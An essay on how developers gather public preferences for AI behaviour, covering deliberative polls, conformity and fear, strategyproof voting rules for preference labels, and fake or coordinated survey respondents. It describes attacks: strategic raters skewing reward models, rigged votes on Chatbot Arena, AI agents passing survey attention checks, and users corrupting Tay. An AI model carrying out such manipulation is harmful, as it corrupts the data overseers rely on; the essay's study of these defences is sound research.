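In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The students repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, though people working alone almost never made that mistake. When one other person answered correctly, the students went along with the majority a quarter as often. Conformity also fell by about two thirds when they wrote their answers down instead of saying them aloud.

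A group can discourage people from stating their views or make it easier to state them. Suppose four people in a group of ten privately think an AI assistant should help users criticise officials, but each will say so only after someone else does. None of them will speak. If one is willing to go first, the other three may follow, as in Kuran's account of how public opinion can suddenly change.

### What people say and what they mark

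The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Its aim, as *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, is to find out what a representative group of citizens would think if they had the time and resources to consider a subject properly. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, has run several with Stanford University. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the one on chatbots in October 2023:

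1. YouGov surveyed about 4,000 people in each of four countries and asked who would like to join an online discussion.
2. It assigned the volunteers either to the discussion or to a control group.
3. Those in the discussion received briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee had checked.
4. They discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, nudged people who had not volunteered to speak, and intervened if anyone was uncivil.
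5. Experts who disagreed with each other answered questions from the groups.
6. Participants and controls answered the survey again, rating each proposal from 0 to 10.

The rest of the group hears what a person says in step 4 but doesn't see what that person marks in step 6. Asch's written answers suggest that this separation matters. The final questionnaire isn't anonymous, though, because researchers have to match each person's two surveys, and participants had agreed to give Stanford their email addresses. Stanford also has transcripts of the discussions. The questionnaire protects someone who fears the group's disapproval, but someone who fears the state has to trust a polling company, a university and their own internet connection. A person who has just defended a proposal aloud may also feel obliged to mark it favourably.

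### Meta's forum in five countries

Meta's October 2024 forum is the most relevant to fear because two of its five countries were authoritarian. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Another 1,033 people only answered the two surveys, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Participants deliberated only with others from their own country.

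The forum was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes nineteen proposals, which covered what agents should remember about users, whether they should ask clarifying questions, how human they should seem, and whether they may help a user with a relationship without the other person knowing. The summary mentions no proposal about the government, the police or censorship.

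The question closest to politics was whether agents should adapt their answers to a region's culture. Yadav reports in *Public Attitudes Toward AI in Saudi Arabia* that support for this rose among Saudi participants, and Hernandez Marquez found in *Exploring AI Perceptions in Turkey* that Turkish participants also favoured it. A culturally adapted assistant might take account of local holidays, or it might avoid subjects that the authorities dislike. Participants could support adaptation without revealing which they had in mind.

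The 2023 forum had asked more pointedly whether chatbots should present the views of a user's national organisations "regardless of their human rights records". But it asked people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who could answer safely. In Saudi Arabia, where courts have jailed people for social media posts, respondents would have had much more reason to hide their views.

Participants also said whether AI had positive effects on their everyday life, their work and their personal life. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab combines the three answers and reports the results for every forum since 2023. The table adds Freedom House's rating of each country.

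| Forum | Country | Freedom House rating | Saw AI as positive, before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | Free | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Germany | Free | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | Spain | Free | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | United States | Free | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | India | Partly free | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | Partly free | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
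| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | Not free | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | South Africa | Free | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2024 | Turkey | Not free | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2025 | India | Partly free | 77.7% | 82.3% | +4.6 |
| 2025 | United States | Free | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

The average rise was about 10 points in countries rated not free, 9 in those rated partly free and 5 in those rated free. I would not read much into these differences. The forums covered different subjects, and India's rise in 2025 was less than half its rise in 2024, although its rating had not changed. Americans moved slightly more than Saudis in 2025. The 2024 forum also averaged fewer than 180 participants per country, so chance could account for several points.

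Fear of the state would also affect the first survey. If it added 10 points to both answers, the change between them would be the same as without it. Fear could produce a rise only if the forum made people feel more closely watched than they did in the first survey, which is possible after a recorded video discussion with strangers. A simpler explanation is that people tried the technology. In Turkey, the share who said they had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

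### What the control group can rule out

Opinions can change between two surveys because of the news, or because the first survey made people think. Researchers remove such changes by subtracting the controls' change from the participants' change:

$$\text{effect} = (P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

In Spain in 2023, participants' average support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible, provided that users know, rose from 5.38 to 6.27. The controls' average rose from 5.35 to 5.55. Subtracting the controls' rise reduces the forum's estimated effect from 0.9 points to about 0.7. The table of opinions about AI includes only the participants' answers, so its figures are not corrected in this way.

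Chang and colleagues say that the control group's main purpose is to show that changes result from the event. It can do that for the event as a whole, but the event combines briefings, experts, discussion, payment and friendly hosts, and the controls had none of these. Comparing the two groups' answers therefore can't distinguish participants who were persuaded by an argument from those who gave way to the group or wanted to please the organisers.

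Even the comparison for the whole event is imperfect. In 2023, only 39% of the people invited to the discussion took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. People who choose to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from those who don't. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports that 271 of the 570 Indians in the two groups completed the second survey in 2024.

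Participants may have answered politely to please Meta if they knew it was behind the forum. Kim, Dale and Tsoir, in *Rebuilding Trust?*, use the 2023 forum to examine whether taking part affects trust in the sponsoring organisation. But participants moved against proposals that would give technology companies more freedom. In 2023, support for using people's past conversations without telling them fell relative to the controls in all four countries, and the fall was significant in three. In a later forum on AI glasses, a product Meta sells, support in India for glasses that automatically determine when to record fell from 52.5% to 39.4%. People who only wanted to please Meta are unlikely to have answered this way, although participants may have wanted to seem careful about privacy.

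Better designs could separate these explanations. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) describes an American experiment that randomly assigned some people to read the briefing material without discussing it, and others to one of four kinds of discussion. Comparing readers with controls who received nothing would show the effect of the information, and comparing readers with discussants would show what the discussion added. Organisers could measure politeness by naming the sponsor to a random half of the participants. A list experiment in the final survey would help less, because with 180 people in a country its margin of error would be more than 25 points.

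### The United States and India in 2025

Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a forum on AI agents in November 2025. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports 503 participants in the United States and India. They favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but became more open to these tasks if users had to approve an action first. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profit organisations, including the one that runs Global Dialogues, checked the briefings. This gives some protection against one-sided briefings, and with six companies involved, participants had no single sponsor's product that was the obvious one to praise.

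Meta's summary gives no before-and-after figures. The forum on AI glasses, held in the same month and the same two countries, is a closer comparison. In India, 50.9% of the 261 participants agreed that the discussion platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions". In the United States, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that 20% of the 319 participants agreed.

The Indian figure is worrying, but a general readiness to agree with statements could explain part of the gap between the countries on whether the platform tried to influence people. After the discussion, 74.1% of Indian participants supported letting governments decide how people may use AI glasses in public (compared with 38.9% of Americans), 71.4% supported letting people decide for themselves (67.9%), 53.3% supported letting companies decide (23.9%), and 50.0% supported leaving it to the AI assistant (19.6%).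 Many Indian participants must have supported several rival answers. Such readiness to agree would also inflate support for any proposal a developer tested in India this way.

The question about governments is more political than anything in the summary of the 2024 forum. Indian support for government rules in public places rose by 9 points during the event. Fear doesn't explain this well, because support for such rules in private places fell by 6 points among the same people. In the United States, support for government rules in public rose by 7 points while "don't know" answers fell by 7, and the average rating barely changed. Most of that rise may come from people who had first answered "don't know".

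Forums routinely reduce nonresponse. In 2023, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and hardly changed among controls. Participants may have formed opinions during the discussion, or may have felt that they ought to have them. Where silence is the safest way to avoid praising a government, pressure to have an opinion could lead people who would have stayed silent to express support they don't feel.

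### Do the groups conform?

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether participants in Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums merely drifted towards the average opinion. If they had, those who had been keener on a proposal than others would still be keener afterwards. The test used Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of respondents before and after the event. It is 1 if all pairs keep the same order and −1 if all reverse it.

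| Forum | Median τ, participants | Median τ, controls | Questions on which participants changed order more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, 32 countries | 0.248 | 0.296 | 69 of 71 |
| 2023, four countries | 0.327 | 0.385 | 41 of 44 |

The share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ)/2. In 2022, this share was about 62% for participants and 65% for controls, a consistent but small difference. Opinions also did not simply converge, since disagreement grew on 39% of the questions among participants in 2022, compared with only 3% among controls.

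Goyal and colleagues take the reordering as a sign that people genuinely reconsidered. It is evidence against everyone drifting towards one average. However, they compared people across the whole forum, which had more than 2,000 small groups in 2022, and each group could have had its own majority. Suppose someone in an enthusiastic group moves from 4 to 7, while someone in a sceptical group moves from 6 to 3. Both have conformed to their group, but their order has reversed. Pressure inside the groups could therefore also have produced the reordering.

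The same researchers studied group discussions at a 2021 event on political and economic reform, with 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities. A language model rated 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). In groups whose average rating was one point higher, members' average opinion of the proposal rose by 1.6 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. Among members who had said nothing about the proposal, it rose by 1.2 points more.

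The silent members had taken no public position, so a wish to seem consistent can't explain why their questionnaire answers moved. The link was also stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, which suggests persuasion. But a majority that argues well may be harder to disagree with. The event had no control group, and people may have absorbed the same arguments from the briefings.

Defenders of deliberative polling have broader evidence. In 2022, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and two co-authors analysed 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 deliberative polls. They found no strong or routine tendency for groups to become more uniform or more extreme, or to move towards the opinions of their more privileged members. Organisers assign people to groups at random, so like-minded people rarely end up only with each other. The software also limits each speaking turn to 45 seconds. *DeliberationBench*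 also cites studies in which participants learned about the subject. In the 2025 forum on AI glasses, the share who could say what an AI "hallucination" is rose from 38% to 55% in the United States and from 39% to 48% in India.

These are good replies to the charge that loud or privileged people dominate, but weaker ones to the concern that participants are afraid to speak. Equal speaking time doesn't help someone who is afraid to use it, and software that nudges quiet people to speak may make it harder for them to stay silent. If everyone in a group is equally afraid, nobody dominates and the group doesn't become more extreme, so the usual tests would not detect the problem.

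Researchers could look for fear by comparing what each participant said in the discussion with what they later marked on the questionnaire. If Saudi participants marked critical answers much more often than they voiced them, and South Africans did not, the discussion probably inhibited the Saudi participants, who then disclosed some of their hidden views on the questionnaire. If the two matched, the result would be harder to interpret, since frightened people may give the safe answer both times. Goyal and colleagues had no straightforward way to match transcripts to survey questions in Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, so organisers would need to plan for this comparison before the forum.

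### What officials allowed in Zeguo

Fishkin and the political scientist Baogang He helped run a deliberative poll in Zeguo, a township in eastern China, in 2005. Local officials had a list of 30 possible public works but could afford less than a third of the total cost. More than 200 randomly chosen residents discussed the list in small groups moderated by schoolteachers, and filled in confidential questionnaires before and after. Support for sewage treatment rose, and the local people's congress funded the residents' top choices. The township later opened its whole budget to discussion.

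Residents of the Chinese township of Zeguo could disagree about sewage and roads without questioning the Communist Party's right to rule. Officials also had reason to want honest answers, because an unpopular road would waste money and cause complaints. The political scientists Baogang He and Mark Warren use the term "authoritarian deliberation" for this kind of consultation, in which a government asks people for their views without giving up control. Zeguo shows that people can discuss public decisions usefully under such a government when it wants to know what they think. It provides no evidence that they would speak freely about censorship or the leadership, which officials had not put on the agenda.

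Agendas are limited outside China too. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that deliberative polls everywhere restrict participants to options someone else has chosen. A company could hold a forum in an authoritarian country and learn a lot about how people want an AI agent to handle their data, but nothing about whether they want it to help them criticise officials. Adding that question might put participants at risk, especially if they had to discuss it aloud with nine strangers.

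### Taking away the audience

Organisers can let people exchange some ideas without having to confront each other directly. On Polis, the tool used for Collective Constitutional AI, people can vote on each other's statements but cannot reply to them. Someone still chooses the subject and invites the participants. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) studies how developers, organisers and participants shaped 119 such conversations.

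Some projects collect votes online and then have people discuss the issues in front of others. In Taiwan, the civic group vTaiwan gathered votes on AI regulation through Polis and used them to choose statements for a workshop in December 2024. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 53% of participants changed their stance on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, but only 30% changed their stance on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. Conformity might have contributed to both shifts, but if it were the only cause, the size of the majority in the room should predict how many people changed their stance. Researchers could check this by taking private votes before, during and after the workshop.

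Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in 2024, removes conversation from group deliberation. Each member of a small group writes an opinion privately. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system selects the statement that does best in a simulated vote. Members then criticise it in writing, and the first model revises it. In tests, British participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

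This protects people from awkward silences and hostile looks, and an unpopular opinion can reach the draft without anyone knowing who wrote it. In a group of five, though, members may still guess. The operator also holds every opinion in its author's own words, which could identify a person more easily than a rating from 0 to 10. A statement that everyone can accept may leave out exactly what a minority was afraid to say, so a developer who wants to measure private preferences should keep the original submissions as well as the agreed text.

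Some people will also refuse to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, found an "AI penalty" among Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one run by people, and expected the AI-run one to be worse. If people who distrust AI stay away, a forum about how AI should behave will miss many of AI's critics, even if the remaining participants feel safe.

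## Strategic answers and rules that resist them

Secrecy doesn't stop people from answering falsely to change the result, so economists have looked for strategyproof rules, under which nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that such rules are hard to find.

Their theorem covers any rule that takes people's rankings of some options and picks a winner, provided that:

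- the rule leaves nothing to chance
- people may rank the options in any order
- at least three of the options can win, given the right rankings

The only strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which one particular person's first choice always wins. A developer who uses rankings to choose among three or more responses therefore can't rule out strategic answers without ignoring everyone but that person.

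The theorem doesn't show that lying is common or easy. People usually have to guess how others will answer before they can gain from a false answer, and a wrong guess can leave them worse off. The theorem also doesn't apply to majority votes between two options, because voting against the option you prefer can only hurt it. A developer could put each proposed principle to a separate yes-or-no vote, and people who judge each principle on its own would have no reason to lie. But if only the ten most popular principles are adopted, people can gain by voting against principles they like that compete with their favourites.

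### How a lie about one response helps another

Each preference label compares two responses, but the reward model combines these labels into a single ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method ranks responses by their Borda score, the average share of comparisons that a response wins. This is exactly true when the developer has unlimited labels and the model can score each response separately.

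Suppose three people rank response A first, B second and C last, while two people rank B first, A second and C last. The two who prefer B then falsely rank C above A.

| | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Two people lie about A and C | 60% | 70% | 20% |

B now has the highest score. The Bradley–Terry formula would put its reward about 0.3 above A's, even though three of the five people still say A is better than B.

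Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the labels for each pair to the majority's choice. The lie here would then fail, because A still wins both of its comparisons by three to two, but the theorem guarantees that other lies would work under that rule.

### The median resists exaggeration but not fear

The theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order, but when the options lie on a scale, people often prefer those closer to their favourite. Someone who wants a restriction level of 9 out of 10, for example, will normally prefer 6 to 5 and 5 to 2. If everyone's preferences follow this pattern, the median is strategyproof.

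Suppose five people want levels 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9.

| Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 (all honest) | 5.2 | 5 |
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 10 (the last person exaggerates) | 5.4 | 5 |
| 6, 6, 5, 6, 9 (the first two are afraid) | 6.4 | 6 |
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 10 (someone adds two fake accounts) | 6.6 | 6 |

Under the mean, the person who wants 9 gains by saying 10. Under the median, that person can change the result only by saying a number below 5, which would lower it. Even together, the people at 6 and 9 could not raise the median.

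If the people who want 2 and 4 are afraid and give the safe answer of 6, the median rises to 6. They like that result less but may accept it to avoid trouble. In Kuran's terms, a strategyproof rule removes what people gain by misreporting to change the outcome, but not what they gain by misreporting to protect their reputation, so fear can still distort the result.

### One rater and a feature nobody cares about

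Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how a strategic rater could affect a language model's training. They assume that each rater values a response as a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy or length, using their own weights. One existing method estimates these weights from each rater's labels, then chooses the behaviour with the highest total value across raters.

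They prove that a single rater can ruin the result. In a version of their example with simple numbers, ten raters care only about accuracy and give it a weight of 0.1 each. An eleventh cares only about formality, with a weight of 1. The model can give one of two responses:

| | Accuracy | Formality | Emoji | True total value | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
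| Response B | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |

None of the raters cares about emoji, but if the eleventh labels responses as if only emoji mattered, with a weight of 1, the method chooses B. That rater gains 0.1 and the other ten lose everything. The example is extreme because the method lets one person claim feelings ten times as strong as anyone else's. Giving every rater the same total weight would prevent this lie, but not every other lie.

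Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best policy. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten value the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise has a total value of 9.9, but a dictator would choose a favourite with a total value of only 1. Picking the dictator at random gives the same total. Strategyproof rules that use chance may also choose between two options fixed in advance, but when there are many possible compromises, those two will rarely include the right one. The *k*-fold loss is a worst case over all possible preferences, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

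### The pessimistic median

To avoid that limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and use a median. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each rater's labels.
2. Find the range of weights that each rater's labels are consistent with.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and repeat this for every combination of weights within those ranges.
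4. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The last step makes the method cautious about features with little data. Using the median stops raters from gaining by exaggeration, because claiming a weight of 100 instead of 1 usually leaves the median unchanged.

The guarantee holds only if the developer knows the relevant features and the model can raise or lower each one independently. Real features are often linked. For example, a chatbot that refuses more requests also helps less, so a rater might misstate their view on one feature to change the other.

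Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights can let a rater gain by lying. The bound on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per rater and grows with the square root of the number of features. Participants in OpenAI's study gave between 30 and 120 comparisons each, while reward models typically use thousands of features, so the bound would offer little protection against lying in that study.

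Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the method approaches the best policy as the number of raters and labels grows. Their proof relies on the median approaching the average, which doesn't happen when opinions are skewed. Suppose six of ten raters give a feature a weight of −1 and four give it +3. The average is +0.6, so the best policy would include the feature, but the median is −1, so the method would avoid it.

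### Deciding each question separately

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful result by ignoring how strongly people feel. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume that each person values a response as a weighted sum of its features. For each question the model will face, they record only which of two responses each person prefers, then combine those votes. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, and voting for the response you like less can only make the model choose it more often.

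Majority voting on each question is one rule that resists strategic answers. Another is random dictatorship, which picks a participant at random for each question and follows that person's choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single trained model can reproduce or closely approximate the average effect of this random selection, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each participant.

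They also find that ordinary training on pooled labels approaches a strategyproof rule as raters become more consistent, provided that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. This result does not apply to the example with A, B and C, where the two liars lost nothing by saying that C was better than A because the model would always give the top-scoring response and never C. The models that Wojtowicz and colleagues study choose between pairs of responses in proportion to the labels. If such a model sometimes had to choose between A and C, the lie would make it pick C more often, which would leave the liars worse off. Training that pushes a model hard towards the highest-scoring response would bring back the incentive to lie.

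These rules can lose much of the achievable benefit when a few people care intensely and many care slightly, and in the worst case random dictatorship loses almost all of it. The loss was limited in the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and 2,387 people's choices between chatbot responses. They treated those choices as honest, so the data don't show whether people would lie less under the new rules. A developer may also dislike a random rule because, if one participant in a thousand wants the model to help with fraud, the model would do so about one time in a thousand.

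### Paying people to tell the truth

Developers could instead pay people more for honest answers, but have no correct answers to check them against. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to two older methods, the Bayesian truth serum and peer prediction, that compare people's answers with each other.

Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict what share of people will give each answer. They earn more for accurate predictions, and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted:

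$$\text{score for an answer} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose 40% of people say that an AI assistant should help users criticise their government, and the average prediction for that answer was 30%. Each of them scores ln(0.40/0.30), or +0.29. If the average prediction for disagreement was 70%, the 60% who disagree each score ln(0.60/0.70), or −0.15.

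The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. People who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do. They should therefore expect others to underestimate it, so their true answer has the best expected score. This works in large samples if people start from similar beliefs and everyone else answers honestly.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays respondents according to how well their answers forecast another person's. If people who like response A tend to have peers who like it too, an answer of A raises the forecast probability that the peer will say A, and the respondent earns more if that forecast is accurate. The organiser has to know in advance how people's opinions are related.

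Experiments provide some support for the truth serum. Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people which items they recognised from lists that included invented ones, and paying them by truth-serum scores reduced false claims. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec published a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some respondents that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The researchers had no records to check these answers against, so they had to assume that a higher figure was more truthful, an assumption that the list experiments on voting undermined.

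In an online experiment that Xi Alice Gao and colleagues published in 2014, players paid through peer prediction learned to coordinate on answers that earned money but revealed nothing. Most players without these payments told the truth.

Neither method works well when respondents are afraid to tell the truth. Suppose most people privately want an assistant to help with criticism of the government, but almost everyone in a survey of 1,000 is afraid to say so. On average, respondents predict that 2% will. If only one person tells the truth, the actual share is 0.1%, and the serum gives that person a score of ln(0.001/0.02), or −3.0. Everyone who gives the safe answer scores about +0.02. The only honest person scores worst because the serum rewards honesty only when others are honest too. Peer prediction has the same weakness, since a false answer that everyone gives is very easy to predict.

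Even a payment that rewarded truthful answers would be small compared with the risk of losing a job or going to prison. It could also add to that risk, because the payment record might reveal a respondent's answer. Paying the bonus to a charity or giving everyone the group's average bonus would avoid such a record but weaken each person's incentive.

### Fake accounts and coordinated voters

A rule's strategyproofness normally depends on each person giving only one answer. In the median example, the person at 9 could not move the result alone, but could move it from 5 to 6 by adding two fake accounts at 10. Similarly, if 1,000 real people prefer response A to B by 55% to 45%, 101 fake accounts that choose B would reverse the majority.

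Coordinated voters can also raise a model's rank by voting on comparisons that don't include it. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare responses from two anonymous models, and their votes determine a ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes. Voting only for one favoured model was inefficient because that model would appear in about 1% of new comparisons. But a vote on any two models can shift the whole ranking, and an attack that used this effect could raise a model's position with only hundreds of rigged votes.

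AI systems have made survey respondents easy to fake. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself with coherent, plausible answers. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, the agent passed nearly all of the filters that online surveys commonly use. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, got similar results with three small, freely available models on a single computer. In 600 attempts at a test survey, which took about three hours, all three models always passed the attention checks on its two question pages. The survey's code made the task easier by describing each input field in a form that the agents could read easily.

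These tests show what agents can do, but not how often they answer real surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing and pasting. They suspected help from a language model in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They found no agents completing surveys alone. However, they couldn't confirm which answers a model had written, or tell answers it had polished from ones it had invented. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, though people can do that without using AI.

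Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, the double list experiment mentioned earlier, found what its title states. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in a reply that Westwood and others overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, another has advised it, and the journal they sent the reply to rejected it. Their argument may still be right, but agents have improved since Xu and Malkin collected their data, so low figures from 2025 offer little reassurance now.

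Fake survey responses are hard to detect reliably. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, 2026) found that existing text detectors did little better than chance against AI agents that imitated a whole respondent. The agents still left traces in their behaviour across a survey. Combining several of these traces worked better than any existing detector, though targeted prompting could remove individual ones. Mercer (*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, 2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that removing bogus respondents generally improves opt-in polls, but that no single method reliably solves the problem. Developers who buy survey data also need to check the seller. In August 2026, a political firm admitted inventing several election polls (ABC News, *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted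 election surveys*, 2026).

In a project on AI values, machine-written answers add noise and can also carry a chatbot's existing opinions into the data that developers use to decide what its opinions should be. If many of the fake respondents use the same model, their answers will also tend to agree, which may look like a consensus.

### Governments that mobilise real people

A government could manipulate a survey without fake accounts by asking officials, soldiers or students to join and telling them what to say. They would pass identity and attention checks because they are real people paying attention. Global Dialogues fills some regional quotas with whoever joins first, so an organised group from one country could take a large share of those places.

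*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) compares such threats with sham elections and voter suppression. Baum separates decisions about whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and shows that people can manipulate each one. For example, a government could keep dissidents out of a survey or use loaded questions. It could also change what people privately value, as governments have done by forcibly assimilating minorities. No rule for combining answers can detect that, because people would then report their new values truthfully.

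Mobilisation might leave visible signs, such as a sudden rush of participants from one country or many nearly identical written answers. Inviting a random sample instead of accepting volunteers would make it much harder for a government to choose the respondents, but the government could still tell everyone what to say.

### Has anyone caught participants doing this?

None of the public-input projects described above has reported catching people who answered falsely to change a model's behaviour. There may have been none, or the organisers may not have looked. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) cites studies finding that workers may misreport for influence or payment, but most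 of those studies propose payment schemes. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters are strategic and prove what would follow. The attack on Chatbot Arena was a simulation.

In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch after users worked together to make it post racist messages. They manipulated Tay by talking to it rather than by answering a survey, but the case shows that some people will organise to corrupt a model without being paid.

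A developer could test for exaggeration. Suppose 2,000 participants rate proposed rules from −10 to 10. The developer tells a random half that the mean rating will decide and the other half that the median will. If people answer strategically, more of the first group should choose −10 or 10. If about 30% of people choose these extremes anyway, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of 4 percentage points. A null result would be reassuring only if participants understood the two rules and believed that their answers mattered.

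### Protecting respondents makes fakes harder to catch

The best defences against fake respondents collect the information that frightened people most want to withhold. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, and they logged internet addresses to find duplicate accounts. Prolific advertises participants whose identity documents it has checked. These measures help to establish that a respondent is a real person, but they also create records that an official could demand.

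Randomly flipping preference labels on people's phones makes the conflict worse, because someone who controls a fake account can bypass the program and send the same label every time. If 1,000 honest people prefer A by 60% to 40% and the program flips 30% of their labels, just over 80 fake accounts that always send B would reverse the majority, compared with just over 200 without the flipping. Weng and colleagues show that no training method can avoid this extra influence in the worst case. Stronger privacy requires more flipping, which increases the influence further. The random flips also hide the repeated patterns that might expose a coordinated group.

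*Public opinion trends in American society* points out that face-to-face interviews almost eliminate AI respondents. But the interviewer then knows where the respondent lives, and in many of the countries that Afrobarometer surveys, people suspect that the government sent the interviewer.

Cryptography can partly solve this problem. One organisation could check people's identities and issue each person a single-use code in a form that it cannot later recognise. The developer would accept one set of answers per code without learning anyone's name. This would stop people from answering more than once, but it would not stop them from letting an AI agent use their code. People in a repressive country might also be afraid to request a code, since the organisation would know who had asked for one.

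## Which answer should count as a person's value

A developer who knew both the stated and the private preferences of a whole country would still have to decide which to train on. Philosophers have argued over a similar choice since the nineteenth century, mostly in debates about how people should vote.

### Private preferences and consent

The simplest argument for counting the private preference is that consent given under threat is not valid. If someone hands over a wallet at gunpoint, we cannot conclude that they wanted to give it away. Likewise, if a respondent who fears arrest says an assistant should never criticise the president, a developer cannot conclude that the respondent wants this.

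Brennan and Pettit, in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), call the matching view of elections the preference ideal. It holds that people should vote for whatever they would choose if they could decide the outcome alone, considering their own interests and anything else they care about. Utilitarians can support it because they want to satisfy as many preferences as possible, and so need to know what those preferences are. Libertarians can support it because no one person can be allowed to choose the government for everyone, and counting each person's preference is the next best thing to giving each a free choice. Answers that people give out of fear are useless for both purposes because they don't reliably show what those people prefer.

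Brennan and Pettit, however, doubt that secrecy reveals these preferences. A single vote almost never decides a large election, so someone in a polling booth loses nothing by voting on a whim, out of anger, or to feel part of the winning side. Anonymous surveys have the same weakness. One respondent among 50,000 can ask for a rude chatbot as a joke, knowing that the answer is very unlikely to produce one.

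Private answers may be whims, which is a good reason to treat them with caution. But that doesn't make answers given out of fear any better, because fear tends to bias answers in favour of the people in power and whims don't. A harder objection is that someone may have a sincere, settled private preference that they have no right to impose on others.

### Having to justify an answer

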